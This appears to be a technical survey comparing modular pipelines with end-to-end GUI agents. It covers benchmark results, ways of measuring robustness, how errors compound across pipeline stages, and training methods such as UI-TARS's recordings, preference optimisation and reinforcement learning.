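# Robustness of modular and end-to-end GUI agents to changes in model, interface and runtime environment

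## How GUI agents are built and what can change around them

A GUI agent, also called a computer-use agent, is an AI system that completes tasks by operating the windows, buttons and menus of a graphical user interface. It clicks, types and scrolls, so in principle it can use any program a person can, including programs with no other interface. Typical tasks are office chores such as filling out online forms and organizing a calendar, both of which OpenAI lists among the uses of its GPT-6 Astra model.

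These agents have improved fast. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, and the best model tested completed 12.24% of them. By August 2026, the top entry on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, scored 90.2%. High scores on a fixed set of tasks don't show whether an agent will still do well when something around it changes, and developers disagree about which way of building agents handles such changes better.

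Before GUI agents existed, early automation tools replayed a recording of a user's clicks or followed a hand-written script, and they broke when a button moved. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao et al., 2025) describes later tools that broke less easily. Ringer looked for the element most similar to the recorded one, and Sikuli matched pictures of buttons instead of using screen coordinates. None of these tools could determine what a button was for.

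### One cycle: adding an event to a calendar

A GUI agent observes, decides and acts in a loop until it finishes a task, such as adding a dentist appointment to a desktop calendar for Tuesday at 3 pm. The harness is the code and prompts that run this loop around the model. It gives the model observations, parses the model's output and executes the chosen action.

The simplest observation is a screenshot. Many harnesses add the accessibility tree, or use it instead. The tree is a structured text description of interface elements that an operating system or browser exposes to assistive software such as screen readers. For the calendar, it might contain a line for a button named "New Event", with its position and size in pixels. Xie and colleagues report that a raw tree can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, so their harness filtered out non-essential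 elements and kept only the tag, name, text, position and size of the others. Some programs also support the tree badly. Optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from an image, can supply some of the missing information. *Agent S* (2024) describes an agent that takes both the screenshot and the tree as input and uses OCR to augment the tree.

The backbone model, a general vision-language or language model, then chooses what to do based on the user's request, the current observation and some history. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, that history was the three most recent observations and actions. The model might choose, for example, to open the form for a new event.

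That choice is still in words, so the agent must find the screen position or interface element it refers to, a step called grounding. The model can copy coordinates from the accessibility tree or estimate them from the screenshot. In a third method, Set-of-Marks, the harness draws numbered boxes on the screenshot and the model answers with a number, which the harness converts into a click. This works well for buttons but less well for dragging across an empty stretch of the calendar from three to four o'clock, where there may be no numbered box. The 2024 models were weak at grounding. GPT-4o completed 5.03% of the OSWorld tasks from screenshots alone and 11.36% from the accessibility tree alone, which supplies the coordinates.

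Finally, the harness runs the action as code, for instance `click(112, 148)`. The form opens, the harness takes a new screenshot and the next cycle begins. The agent still has to type the title, set the time and press the Save button. It can also wait, or end the run by declaring the task finished or impossible. If it doesn't end the run, the harness stops it at a step limit, which was 15 in the 2024 experiments and is commonly 100 for recent leaderboard entries.

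### Four designs

Separate programs or a single neural network can read the screen, choose a step and ground it, which means locating where on the screen to act. Most agents are close to one of four designs between those extremes.

A modular pipeline is a GUI agent built from separate components (perception, text extraction, planning, execution) joined by prompts and code. Mobile-Agent, a phone agent that Sang and colleagues discuss, runs object detection and OCR on each screenshot and passes the results to a general-purpose model, the backbone. With the calendar, a detector would box everything that looks clickable, OCR would read the labels, and the backbone would choose from that list. Many pipelines have further parts, and *OmegaUse* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions verifiers, which check the agent's work, and memory buffers. The backbone can be replaced, and *Agent S* gives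 results with two, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet.

A planner and grounder pair shortens the chain to two models. The planner writes an instruction such as "click the New Event button at the top left", and the grounder returns a point on the screen. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* benchmark site, the planner is usually a GPT-family model and the grounder a more specialised one. UGround, one such grounder, was trained on 1.3 million screenshots.

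Other GUI agents run a general model in a thin loop, where the harness does little more than send it screenshots and pass on its actions. The same model decides which button to press and finds it on the screen. It can also hold a conversation or write code, and a prompt directs it to computer use. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on the verified version of OSWorld with this setup, without an accessibility tree.

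An end-to-end agent, also called a native agent, is a single model trained to take screenshots as input and output actions. The standard example is UI-TARS (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Training on recorded sequences of screens and actions puts the whole cycle, from reading the screen to clicking on it, into the parameters of one network.

Sang and colleagues express the contrast between the extremes in symbols. Let π_θ be the model's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions given its trained parameters θ. In a pipeline the final action is

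a = f_pipeline(π_θ),

where f_pipeline is the hand-made logic wrapped around the model. In what they call a model-native agent, π_agent ≡ π_θ: the agent's policy simply is the model's policy. The identity is an idealisation. Even the thinnest harness resizes screenshots, trims the history and parses output, so a little of f_pipeline survives in every working agent, and with it a little hand-written code that a change can upset.

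Papers draw the line between "modular" and "end-to-end" in different places. Sang and colleagues ask whether developers trained a capability into a model, so they class UGround as model-native, although a grounding model cannot complete a task alone. Qin and colleagues ask whether a single model does the whole job. Zhang and colleagues describe their work as end-to-end model training, yet train one model for grounding and another for navigation. Yutori's table headed "Foundation E2E GUI" includes both general and specialised models. The distinction between general and specialised models is not clear-cut either, since one leaderboard classes one version of UI-TARS as general and its successor as specialised.

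From here on, "end-to-end agent" means only a single model trained for GUI use. A planner paired with a grounder counts as an intermediate design, even if its developers trained both for GUI use. A general model in a thin loop is described in those words and not as an end-to-end agent. An experiment that compares a pipeline with a general model in a thin loop is therefore not, strictly, evidence about end-to-end training.

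### Four kinds of change

The first is a change of model. For example, the provider retires the version of the backbone model that a calendar agent uses, and the developer switches to its successor without changing any prompts.

An interface change alters what the software looks like or contains. For example, an update might replace the "New Event" button at the top left of the calendar with a plus sign at the bottom right. Websites often change in this way. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports more than 300 fixes to the OSWorld benchmark, some needed because live sites had changed their layout, search forms or URLs.

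The runtime environment is the machine and the conditions under which the software runs, including screen resolution, stray pop-ups and network blocks. On a slow laptop, for example, the event form might take five seconds to appear, and the agent would type the title before the form was there. One of the benchmark's setup scripts was also vulnerable to slow loading. It pressed the down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to put the cursor on the ninth line of a document. If the word processor had not finished loading, the task started in the wrong state.

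The last kind of change is in the task. An agent that developers tested on scheduling single appointments might have to schedule a fortnightly meeting across two time zones, or schedule single appointments in a calendar program it has not encountered before.

A case can seem to fit two of these categories. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor to OSWorld, separates events that change the state of the task from events that change only what is on screen between observation and action. If an email arrives moving a dentist appointment to four o'clock, the right answer changes, so the case counts as a change of task. If a notification covers the Save button just after the screenshot is taken, the right answer stays the same, and the case counts as a change in the runtime environment.

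### Measuring robustness

A perturbation is a controlled change to the interface, environment or instruction that leaves the user's goal the same. To measure its effect, an experimenter runs an agent on the same tasks with and without the perturbation, and keeps everything else fixed, including the starting files, model version and step limit. Virtual machines make this practical because a saved snapshot restores the computer to the same state before every attempt. Comparing the two runs task by task removes a large source of error, the differences in difficulty between tasks.

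An agent can pass a task in the morning and fail it in the afternoon with nothing altered, because language models usually pick their output with some randomness and a page may load a moment later than it did before. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks in a clean run and 54 in a perturbed one. If it failed six tasks it had passed before and passed no new ones, the perturbation probably had an effect. If it failed 20 it had passed before and passed 14 new ones, two clean runs might differ just as much, and only repeating the clean run can show whether they do.

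The leaderboard indicates the size of this noise. Agent S3, a later version of Agent S, scored 62.6% with GPT-5 as its backbone, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, so a four-point drop from one clean run to one perturbed run is near the limit of what chance would produce. With ten runs in each condition, that limit falls to about 1.3 points. Most leaderboard entries rest on a single run, so their listed standard deviation of 0.0 means that nobody has measured the spread, not that the agent is perfectly consistent.

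There are two common ways to state the loss. The absolute drop is the clean success rate minus the perturbed one, in percentage points. The relative drop divides that difference by the clean rate:

relative drop = (clean − perturbed) / clean

The two can rank agents in opposite order, as these invented figures show.

| | Clean | Perturbed | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 25% |
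| Agent B | 30% | 18% | 12 points | 40% |

Agent B is more robust when measured by absolute drop, but agent A is more robust by relative drop, since it keeps three quarters of its successes while B keeps three fifths. Absolute drops make weak agents look robust, because an agent that starts at 12% cannot lose more than 12 points. The relative drop corrects for this but becomes erratic when the clean rate is low. For an agent with a clean rate of 5%, losing one point to noise is a relative drop of 20%. Both measures should therefore be reported with the clean rate. Someone who already relies on agent A might also care that its failure rate has doubled, from 20% to 40%.

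Many of the published scores come from OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux in programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. Each task starts from a prepared state in a virtual machine, and a script inspects the final state, so any route to the right result counts. Thirty tasks are impossible, and the agent has to recognise this. Students who did not know the tasks beforehand completed 72.36%, with a median time of just under two minutes per task. Many evaluations use only 361 tasks, leaving out eight that depend on Google Drive and often fail to start. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 much longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each, and its scores are lower. The best agent in the June 2026 paper completed 20.6%, and Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.33%.

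An ordinary OSWorld score comes only from the clean condition, so it can serve as a baseline for a robustness test but can't replace one. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark task by task, found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal and that in another 30% scripts can replace much of the clicking. A moved button will barely affect an agent that takes those routes, so a small drop in its score would be weak evidence of how well it reads a screen. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, and the maintainers keep revising the instructions. A clean run from one month therefore can't be fairly compared with a perturbed run from another, even if the task numbers match.

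## Why a small change can break a chain of modules

Each stage of a modular pipeline works from the output of earlier ones. Critics of the design argue that the stages depend on one another in ways that are undocumented and that no code checks. A new icon or font can cause one stage to produce output that is wrong but in the right format, so later stages process it as usual.

### From screenshot to click

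OmniParser, a Microsoft Research tool, is a good example of these dependencies because its developers published several of its failures. It applies the Set-of-Marks method, numbering the elements of a screenshot so that a general model can pick one. Lu, Yang and colleagues used it with GPT-4V, which could not give the exact coordinates of a button (*OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, 2024). On ScreenSpot, a test of finding elements from written instructions, GPT-4V scored 16.2% alone and 73.0% with OmniParser.

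When the agent in the calendar example has to press "New Event", an icon detector first draws a box around everything that looks clickable. Lu and colleagues trained this detector on about 67,000 screenshots of popular web pages and took the correct boxes from the pages' code. The later stages treat its list of boxes as complete. If an update replaces the button with a pale plus sign that has no border, the detector may miss it, and nothing in the list will show that a button is missing.

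The detector can still work on unfamiliar screens, though. Lu and colleagues used it to replace a detector made for Android icons in an existing phone agent, and added descriptions of the icons. The agent's score on a phone benchmark rose from 53.0% to 57.7%, although the new detector was trained only on web pages.

Next, OCR reads the text on the screen and draws a box around each piece. The later stages need the words to be right and each box to fit a single clickable element. *SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of errors in language-model agents, lists low-resolution screenshots, font artefacts and visual noise as typical causes of OCR mistakes, which can send the agent to the wrong element. A misread label is still a string of characters, so it raises no error. The boxes can also be wrong. In one failure Lu and colleagues describe, the task was to click the bold word "MORE", but OCR returned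 one larger box around the text that contained it. OmniParser clicks the centre of a box, which in this case was outside the link.

Code then merges the two lists, removes boxes that overlap by more than 90%, and numbers the rest. If a new theme adds space around labels, a button and its text may overlap by less than 90%, and the merged list will then contain the button twice.

A captioning model describes what each icon does, but it receives only the cropped icon, without the rest of the screen. In another reported failure, the target was a "More information" button with three dots in the upper right corner. The detector boxed it correctly, but the captioning model described it as "a loading or buffering indicator", which three dots can also mean. It might also describe the calendar's new plus sign as a zoom button.

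GPT-4V then receives the numbered screenshot, the descriptions and the task, and picks a box. This works only if the descriptions are specific enough to distinguish the elements. On a screen with seven alarms, each with the same kind of switch, GPT-4V failed to pick the switch for the 7:30 alarm. It also made more mistakes on crowded screens. In a test of 112 tasks, it picked the right box every time on screens with fewer than ten boxes, but 90% of the time on screens with more than 40. A redesign that puts more elements on one screen could therefore lower accuracy even if every box and description stays correct.

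Finally, code extracts the box number from the model's reply and clicks that box. The prompt specifies the wording of the reply, but a new version of the model might instead say that it prefers box 14 to box 12. A parser that takes the last number would then click box 12. A reply with no number is better, because the parser fails visibly and the harness can query the model again.

Whether a mistake stays hidden depends on how developers connect the modules, and *Mobile-Agent* (Wang, Xu et al., 2024) has both a connection that reveals mistakes and one that can hide them. GPT-4V names the text or icon to tap, and separate tools find it. If OCR can't find the named text, the harness prompts GPT-4V to choose again, so the mismatch is detected. For an icon, GPT-4V gives a colour and shape, a detector boxes all the icons on the screen, and an image-matching model picks the box most similar to the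 description. The model picks a box even when none contains the right icon, and the agent taps it, so the mistake stays hidden. Later phone agents kept much of this chain. For example, *Mobile-Agent-RAG* (2025) combines two OCR models with an icon detector and a captioning model.

Silent failures of this sort also occur in working software. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 open-source GUI agents. It started from about 2,000 issue reports, confirmed 99 defects, and then checked whether each mistake also occurred in the other agents, which brought the total to 335 confirmed failures. In 119 of these, or 36%, the agent did the wrong thing and no error stopped it. The study also found mismatched tool-call formats in 63% of the agents. It collected failures but did not measure how often they happen in ordinary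 use. The failures also occurred outside pipelines. Just 15% of the agents relied mainly on added detectors, OCR or grounding modules, while in 38% a vision-language model gave coordinates directly from the screenshot.

### Upkeep, learning and compatibility

In the UI-TARS paper, Qin and colleagues name three drawbacks of pipelines: the maintenance they require, their failure to learn from experience, and incompatibility between modules. They conclude that pipelines "ultimately remain brittle" in the real world. They present these drawbacks as part of their case for their own end-to-end design, without an experiment that isolates any of the three, so their claims need support from other sources.

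On maintenance, they argue that developers have to rewrite prompts and rules by hand whenever a task or interface changes. Mobile-Agent-E, a later phone agent, writes reusable shortcuts for itself, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) list in full in *Mobile-Agent-E*. One shortcut that would need rewriting after an interface change creates a note by tapping the point (929, 2053) and typing the text. Its precondition is that the notes app is open and shows an "Add" button, an orange icon with a pencil. If an update moves the button, the precondition still holds but the tap misses it. If the update turns the button blue and leaves it in place, an agent that checks the precondition strictly will refuse a shortcut that still works.

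Some hand-written parts are less fragile. In *Mobile-Agent-v2*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave their agent plain-language instructions for tasks it had failed. They argue that such instructions keep working when the interface changes size or colour. This is plausible, since "tap the Add button" contains no coordinates, but they report no experiment that varies size or colour.

Pipelines are also criticized for rarely using new experience to update the underlying model's parameters. Developers edit prompts instead, and the agent often fails as its tasks move away from the ones they had in mind. Mobile-Agent-E partly addresses this by storing written tips and shortcuts after each task for later use. With GPT-4o as the backbone, this raised its score on 25 tasks from 75.1% to 86.9%, where the score is the share of a checklist that a human judge considered fulfilled. But the memory can store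 mistakes. A shortcut for switching apps and searching left out the tap that opens the new app, so any later task that used it would repeat the error. An end-to-end model doesn't learn after release either unless its developers keep training it, but its developers can retrain everything together on the new interface.

The walk-through above shows an incompatibility between modules. According to Qin and colleagues, an inconsistency in any one module can make the whole pipeline fail. Finding the cause usually takes an expert. In the "MORE" example, the agent clicked in the wrong place, and the fault could have been in the detector, OCR, the merging code, GPT-4V or the rule about clicking the centre.

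*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by engineers at Google, makes a broader version of this argument, which it calls the CACE principle ("Changing Anything Changes Everything"). A trained model weighs its inputs against one another, so a shift in the values of one input may change the importance of all the others. The paper extends the principle to settings, thresholds and the selection of training data.

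Improving one module can therefore harm another. If an upstream signal has always been slightly off, the model that uses it has probably adapted to the error, and an unannounced correction will disrupt it. In a GUI pipeline, this adaptation is often in the prompt. Mobile-Agent-E started with a hand-written tip that screenshots may show partial text left in text boxes from earlier input, and that this does not count as an error. Presumably somebody added the tip because the agent kept raising false alarms. With a better model that no longer raises them, the tip might only make the agent ignore text that really is in the wrong place.

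Sculley and colleagues also warn about glue code, the code that moves data into and out of ready-made packages. It tends to tie a system to the peculiarities of one package, and they estimate that a mature system may be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code. They suggest that building a clean native solution may then cost less than reusing the package, which closely resembles the argument for end-to-end agents.

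The principle also applies to single models. It was originally about the inputs of one model, where entanglement is if anything worse because no boundary separates the parts. For example, retraining an end-to-end agent on a redesigned calendar may change how it handles spreadsheets. One remedy Sculley and colleagues propose is to keep a frozen copy of an upstream signal until someone has checked the new version. A pipeline's developers can do that with an OCR model, which protects them from changes in OCR but not from changes in the calendar itself.

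### How errors multiply

The best-known objection to pipelines is arithmetical. Zhang and colleagues put it in words when they write that modular pipelines are prone to error accumulation. To put it in numbers, suppose that a pipeline has four stages with these invented success rates: element detection 0.97, text extraction 0.95, choice of element 0.93 and execution 0.98. If every stage has to succeed, the success rate for one step is

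0.97 × 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84,

and the rate for a task of ten steps is

0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17.

Each module performs well on its own, yet the agent fails five tasks out of six. If a new font in the calendar lowers the success rate of text extraction from 0.95 to 0.85, the success rate per step drops to 0.75 and the rate for the task to about 6%. The agent then fails two thirds of the tasks it used to complete, even though the other three modules work as well as before.

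This calculation treats every mistake as fatal. Real agents can often see that a click did nothing and try again. Suppose that the agent detects every failed step, can undo any damage, and gets one more attempt. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, so its success rate is

1 − (1 − 0.84)² ≈ 0.97,

which gives 77% over ten steps. With the weaker text extraction, the result is 53%.

A retry helps only if it can produce a different result. If the new font leads OCR to misread a label, OCR will probably misread it again on the same screen. Suppose all the additional misreadings repeat this way. Then about 89% of steps are unaffected (0.85 / 0.95) and succeed at the old rate with a retry, so the agent completes about 25% of tasks.

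| Ten-step task | Old font | New font | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 17% | 6% | 67% |
| One retry, errors independent | 77% | 53% | 31% |
| One retry, new misreadings repeat | 77% | 25% | 67% |

Retrying improves the agent's performance both with and without the change. It makes the agent more robust only when the change causes intermittent errors, such as timeouts on a slow page.

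Mobile-Agent's results allow a rough check of the formula against a real pipeline. Wang and colleagues tested the agent on 33 phone tasks, in three groups of 11. In the middle group, runs averaged 7.9 steps, and an average of 77% of the steps in a run were correct. Assuming no recovery from errors, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.77^7.9, or 13%, but the agent completed nine of the 11 tasks, or 82%.

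Two things explain most of the gap. First, the mistakes were clustered. Five of the 11 runs had none, whereas independent errors would have left only one or two runs without mistakes. Second, four of the six runs with mistakes still succeeded. Across all 33 tasks, 13 runs included at least one wrong or useless step, and eight of those reached the goal. In one of them, the agent took ten steps to download an app, half of them wrong, when a person needs four. The tasks were fairly forgiving, though, since searching twice for the same app does no harm, while sending the same email twice might.

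Recovery was about as common in more specialised software. *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes materials-science programs, reports on runs by Doubao-seed-1-8, a general model. About 30% of the inspected runs contained at least one grounding error, and the agent corrected itself in half of those but never recovered in the rest. In one of the unrecovered runs, it kept clicking the wrong toolbar icons until it had 19 data grids, and it ran out of steps before comparing the two spectra as the task required.

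One error can also lead to another, so the independence assumption overestimates how often the agent will succeed. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes an agent that had to install an editor extension from a file. It opened the File menu by mistake, looked there for a command that belongs to the Extensions panel, and eventually abandoned its original plan. Mobile-Agent-v2 has a module meant to prevent this. It compares the screens before and after each action, returns to the earlier page if the action went wrong, and leaves failed actions out of the history so that they can't cause mistakes in later steps.

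That module had a much smaller effect than the retry calculation would suggest. When Wang and colleagues removed it from Mobile-Agent-v2, success fell from 88.6% to 86.4% on basic tasks and from 61.4% to 54.5% on advanced ones. The rest of the agent still received a new screenshot after every action, so it could probably recover from many mistakes without the module. The module also made mistakes of its own, with an accuracy between 79% and 100% depending on the type of task.

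Multiplying the rates also ignores that one stage can make the others more accurate. By the formula, adding a stage can never raise the total, because it multiplies the product by a number no greater than one. When Lu and colleagues added text and icon descriptions to OmniParser's prompt, however, GPT-4V chose the right box 93.8% of the time, up from 70.5%. On single-step phone tasks at the basic level, GPT-4V succeeded in 92.7% of cases inside Mobile-Agent-v2 and in 2.7% without it. OmniParser and Mobile-Agent-E also pass on the original screenshot along with the list of elements, so a later stage can sometimes correct an earlier one, and the click can be right even though a stage failed.

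### A single model also makes mistakes at every step

The same arithmetic applies to end-to-end agents. One that gets 84% of its steps right will also complete 17% of ten-step tasks if it can't recover. Zhang and colleagues report that OmegaUse, which they trained for GUI use, chose the right action in 79.1% of steps on one phone benchmark and 74.24% on another. Raised to the tenth power, these rates give ten-step completion rates of 10% and 5%. These figures understate the agent's performance because such tests compare each action with a recorded one and can count a valid alternative as wrong. The same caution applies to step accuracies for pipelines.

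The types of mistake are also similar. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) sorts the failures of agents built on vision-language models into four types: a wrong plan, a misreading of the screen, a failure to infer which actions are available, and a click that misses its target. Most of these clearly correspond to a module in a pipeline. Combining the modules in one network removes the hand-made connections between them, but the network still has to do each module's job.

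Developers of end-to-end agents describe compounding errors much as critics of pipelines do. Xiaomi's SeerRay Team (2026) write in *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* that a mistake in tapping, typing or deciding when to stop can send a run persistently off course. They add that a model trained mostly on recordings of successful runs is poor at recognising and correcting its own errors, because it has rarely encountered any. They therefore train on failed runs, with corrections and demonstrations of how to recover.

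The harness around an end-to-end agent can fail silently too. Shao and colleagues found an example in UI-TARS-desktop, an application that runs a vision-language model on a user's computer. The agent correctly typed a WhatsApp greeting and clicked where it saw the send button, but UI-TARS-desktop's own transparent status window lay on top and received the click, so the message was never sent. The harness did not check which window would receive the click, so a better model in the same harness could have failed in the same way.

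The formula alone therefore gives no reason to prefer end-to-end agents. In the example, a single model would beat the pipeline after the font change if it got more than 75% of its steps right and recovered as often as the pipeline. That depends on how much the new font affects the model's reading of the screen, and multiplying success rates doesn't measure that effect.

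## Why training one model end to end is said to generalise better

A single model will cope with the calendar's new font if it has learned to read many fonts in training. Qin and colleagues base their case for end-to-end agents on this kind of learning. They call pipelines design-driven and end-to-end models data-driven, and they claim four advantages for the data-driven approach.

### Four claimed advantages

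One claim is that an end-to-end model can learn from new data as a whole. Suppose developers record people using the redesigned calendar. In a pipeline, the recordings might improve the icon detector, but someone would still have to edit the planner's prompt. End-to-end training compares the model's action with the recorded one and adjusts the parameters that contributed to the difference, so the parameters that recognise the new plus sign and those that choose the next step can change together.

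Developers also do less engineering by hand. In a pipeline, they decide when to call the planner, what its prompt contains and when to check the result. An end-to-end model learns the usual order of steps from demonstrations or practice, so for a new layout somebody has to produce new examples instead of new rules.

The claim most relevant to robustness is that knowledge transfers between programs because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. What it learns about date pickers on travel websites may help it in an unfamiliar calendar, whereas a rule written for one app doesn't help in another. But bad habits can transfer too. A model that has mostly seen Save buttons at the bottom right may look for one there in a program that puts it at the top.

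Finally, an end-to-end agent can keep improving from use. Developers record the agent at work, train on the recordings and release a better model, which then reaches situations the old one never reached.

### Training on recordings

Qin and colleagues built UI-TARS by further training Qwen-2-VL, an open vision-language model, on about 50 billion tokens. They first taught it to read screens, using screenshots from websites, apps and operating systems. Parsing tools recorded the type, position and text of each element. The model learned to describe single elements and whole screens, answer questions about them and find numbered markers.

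The model also learned to compare two consecutive screenshots and explain what had changed. Some pairs showed animations or background updates, so the model could learn that a screen may change without a click. That might help it handle a slow page or a stray pop-up. The paper's only ablation (an experiment that removes one ingredient) concerns written reasoning, so we don't know how much these screenshot pairs contribute.

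The developers used one vocabulary of actions across platforms. A click on a desktop and a tap on a phone are the same action, and scrolling, dragging and typing are also shared, while a few actions, such as long presses, exist on one platform only. The model gives positions relative to the size of the screen. A button at (960, 270) on a 1920 × 1080 screen is at (0.5, 0.25), and it has the same relative position on a 2560 × 1440 screen if the layout scales evenly. Many layouts don't, because toolbars often keep their size in pixels, so the model still has to locate the button visually.

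Before each action, UI-TARS writes a short thought. The recordings contained no thoughts, so the developers had a vision-language model write them, at first by showing it the recorded action. This could produce explanations that matched the action only by coincidence. They therefore also had an early version of UI-TARS write several thoughts and actions without showing it the recorded action, and kept the thoughts that led to that action.

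The ablation compared UI-TARS with and without these thoughts. On three benchmarks that had matching training data, thoughts made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse when it had one attempt per step. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks with no matching training data, they made the model significantly better. This is some evidence that written reasoning helps with unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't favour end-to-end agents in particular, since the planner in a pipeline can write out its reasoning too.

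The last stage used the agent's own mistakes. UI-TARS attempted tasks on hundreds of virtual machines, and annotators marked its wrong steps and supplied the right ones. They also labelled what to do after a mistake. For example, if the agent had closed a web page instead of bookmarking it, the next step was to reopen the page.

The developers then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse actions. For a wrong action a and its correction a′, the loss that training tries to reduce is

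loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(a′)/π₀(a′)) − log(π(a)/π₀(a)) ] ).

π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an action, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose the model initially gives the wrong action a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.2. With β set to 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.11. With 15 steps per task, this stage raised the largest model's OSWorld score from 18.8% to 22.7%.

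### The shortage of recordings

The better generalisation claimed for end-to-end models depends on training recordings that connect what was on the screen, what the user was thinking and what the user did. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people have rarely made such recordings, and that this limits how well end-to-end agents generalise across real situations. A pipeline's developers can instead train each module on its own dataset, and such datasets are fairly easy to make.

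The imbalance shows in the public datasets the paper drew on, which included 14.8 million labelled elements from web pages but only 6,400 recordings of multi-step web tasks. There were 145,000 such recordings for phones and none for desktop computers, so the developers had to record desktop tasks themselves. They concede that agents like theirs still rely heavily on people for labels and guidance, which weakens the claim about continued improvement. Annotators reviewed some of the runs and revised the task list between rounds of training.

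Recordings can also go out of date. Sang and colleagues, who favour end-to-end training, point out that layout changes, pop-ups or backend updates can make the same web page differ between visits. A sequence of actions that worked when recorded may therefore fail later, and a model that has memorised it would then fail too.

### Practice in live environments

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), also from ByteDance, describes an attempt to overcome the shortage. According to the report, the first generation of GUI agents, which learned largely from human demonstrations, suffered from "limited generalization and poor robustness in complex environments". To get richer demonstrations, the developers installed recording software on annotators' own computers and had them think aloud while working. Some annotators were novices who had to work out unfamiliar tasks, which produced examples of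 exploring and recovering from mistakes.

Other annotators worked alongside the agent, and at each step they accepted the action the latest model proposed or substituted a better one. Their recordings therefore covered the situations that model got into, including any that an expert working alone would not have encountered.

The developers then used multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a whole task in a live environment and receives a reward that depends mainly on the outcome. The tasks included searching for information, operating 690 websites and playing browser games. When a run goes better than expected, training makes its actions more likely, but each update is capped so that one lucky run doesn't change the model too much. The developers also used successful runs as demonstrations in the next round of training, and weaker ones in an earlier, broader stage.

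Rewards are difficult to assign when no script can check the result. For general website tasks, UI-TARS-2 itself used the text history and the last five screenshots to judge whether a run had succeeded. On 300 runs that people had labelled, its F1 score, which penalises both missed successes and false ones, was 83.8 out of 100. It produced relatively many false positives, so training sometimes rewarded failed runs. The developers argue that this did little harm because a failed run can still contain many correct steps.

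UI-TARS-2 also complicates the idea of a whole system learning together. Reinforcement learning on all domains at once was too unstable and expensive, so the developers trained separate specialists from a common starting point and averaged their parameters:

θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ,

where θ₁ to θₙ are the specialists' parameters and the weights α are non-negative and add up to 1. The merged model did almost as well as the best specialist in each domain. It runs as a single model, but the specialists learned separately during this stage, so lessons from the games could not affect how the web specialist learned.

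### What the 2025 results compared

When UI-TARS came out in January 2025, its headline results were 24.6% on OSWorld with 50 steps, against 22.0% for Claude, and 46.6% on AndroidWorld, against 34.5% for GPT-4o. Neither rival was a modular pipeline. Both were general models, and Qin and colleagues counted Claude's computer-use version as a native agent like their own. Their full results include more informative comparisons:

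| Agent | Design | OSWorld, 15 steps | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B | End-to-end | 22.7% | 46.6% |
| Aguvis-72B | End-to-end | 10.3% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o with Aria-UI | Planner and grounder | 15.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o with Aguvis | Planner and grounder | 17.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude computer use | General model | 14.9% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o | General model | 5.0% | 34.5% |

UI-TARS beat every planner and grounder pair on OSWorld. On AndroidWorld it beat the best pair by 1.8 points, or two tasks out of 116. Aguvis, another model trained for GUI use, did worse alone than pairs in which GPT-4o planned and an Aguvis model located the elements (the AndroidWorld pair used a smaller Aguvis). End-to-end design was evidently not enough to beat a pair. Both UI-TARS and Aguvis were built on Qwen-2-VL, so they differed mainly in their training.

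### Evidence that skills transfer

Multimodal Mind2Web measures generalisation more directly. It tests how well an agent chooses the next action on recorded web pages, with separate sets for new tasks on familiar sites, unfamiliar sites and unfamiliar subject areas. In Qin and colleagues' results, UI-TARS-72B got 68.6% of steps right on familiar sites, 63.5% on unfamiliar sites and 62.1% in unfamiliar subject areas. A pipeline of GPT-4V and OmniParser got 39.4%, 36.5% and 42.0% on the same three sets.

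UI-TARS was about 20 points better than the pipeline even in unfamiliar areas, so it did transfer much of what it had learned. However, it lost about a tenth of its accuracy between the first set and the last, while the pipeline lost none. This is probably because the training data for UI-TARS included Mind2Web recordings. The pipeline's modules presumably weren't trained on them, so the "familiar" sites were no more familiar to them than the others.

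The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* reports a gain that is harder to explain by familiarity. Most of the reinforcement learning on GUI tasks took place in a browser, yet it raised the OSWorld score from 43.0% to 47.5% and the AndroidWorld score from 64.6% to 73.3%. Something learned on websites helped on desktops and phones. However, the agent had already trained on other platforms in earlier stages. The same training might also have improved a pipeline's planner, but no one tested this.

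In a second, better-controlled experiment in the report, the developers trained one model to find information either through the screen alone or with additional tools such as a terminal. It practised about half as much with each interface as models trained on only one, but it still outperformed the screen-only model on screen-only tasks. This supports the claim that shared parameters let skills transfer from one interface to another.

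Skills seem to transfer partly between operating systems. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which adding training data from a second operating system improved a model's performance on the first. But a model trained on only one system did worse on the other than a model trained directly on the other. By analogy, training on recordings of many calendar apps should help a model use a new one, but less than training on recordings of the new app would.

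### Where end-to-end agents stand in late 2026

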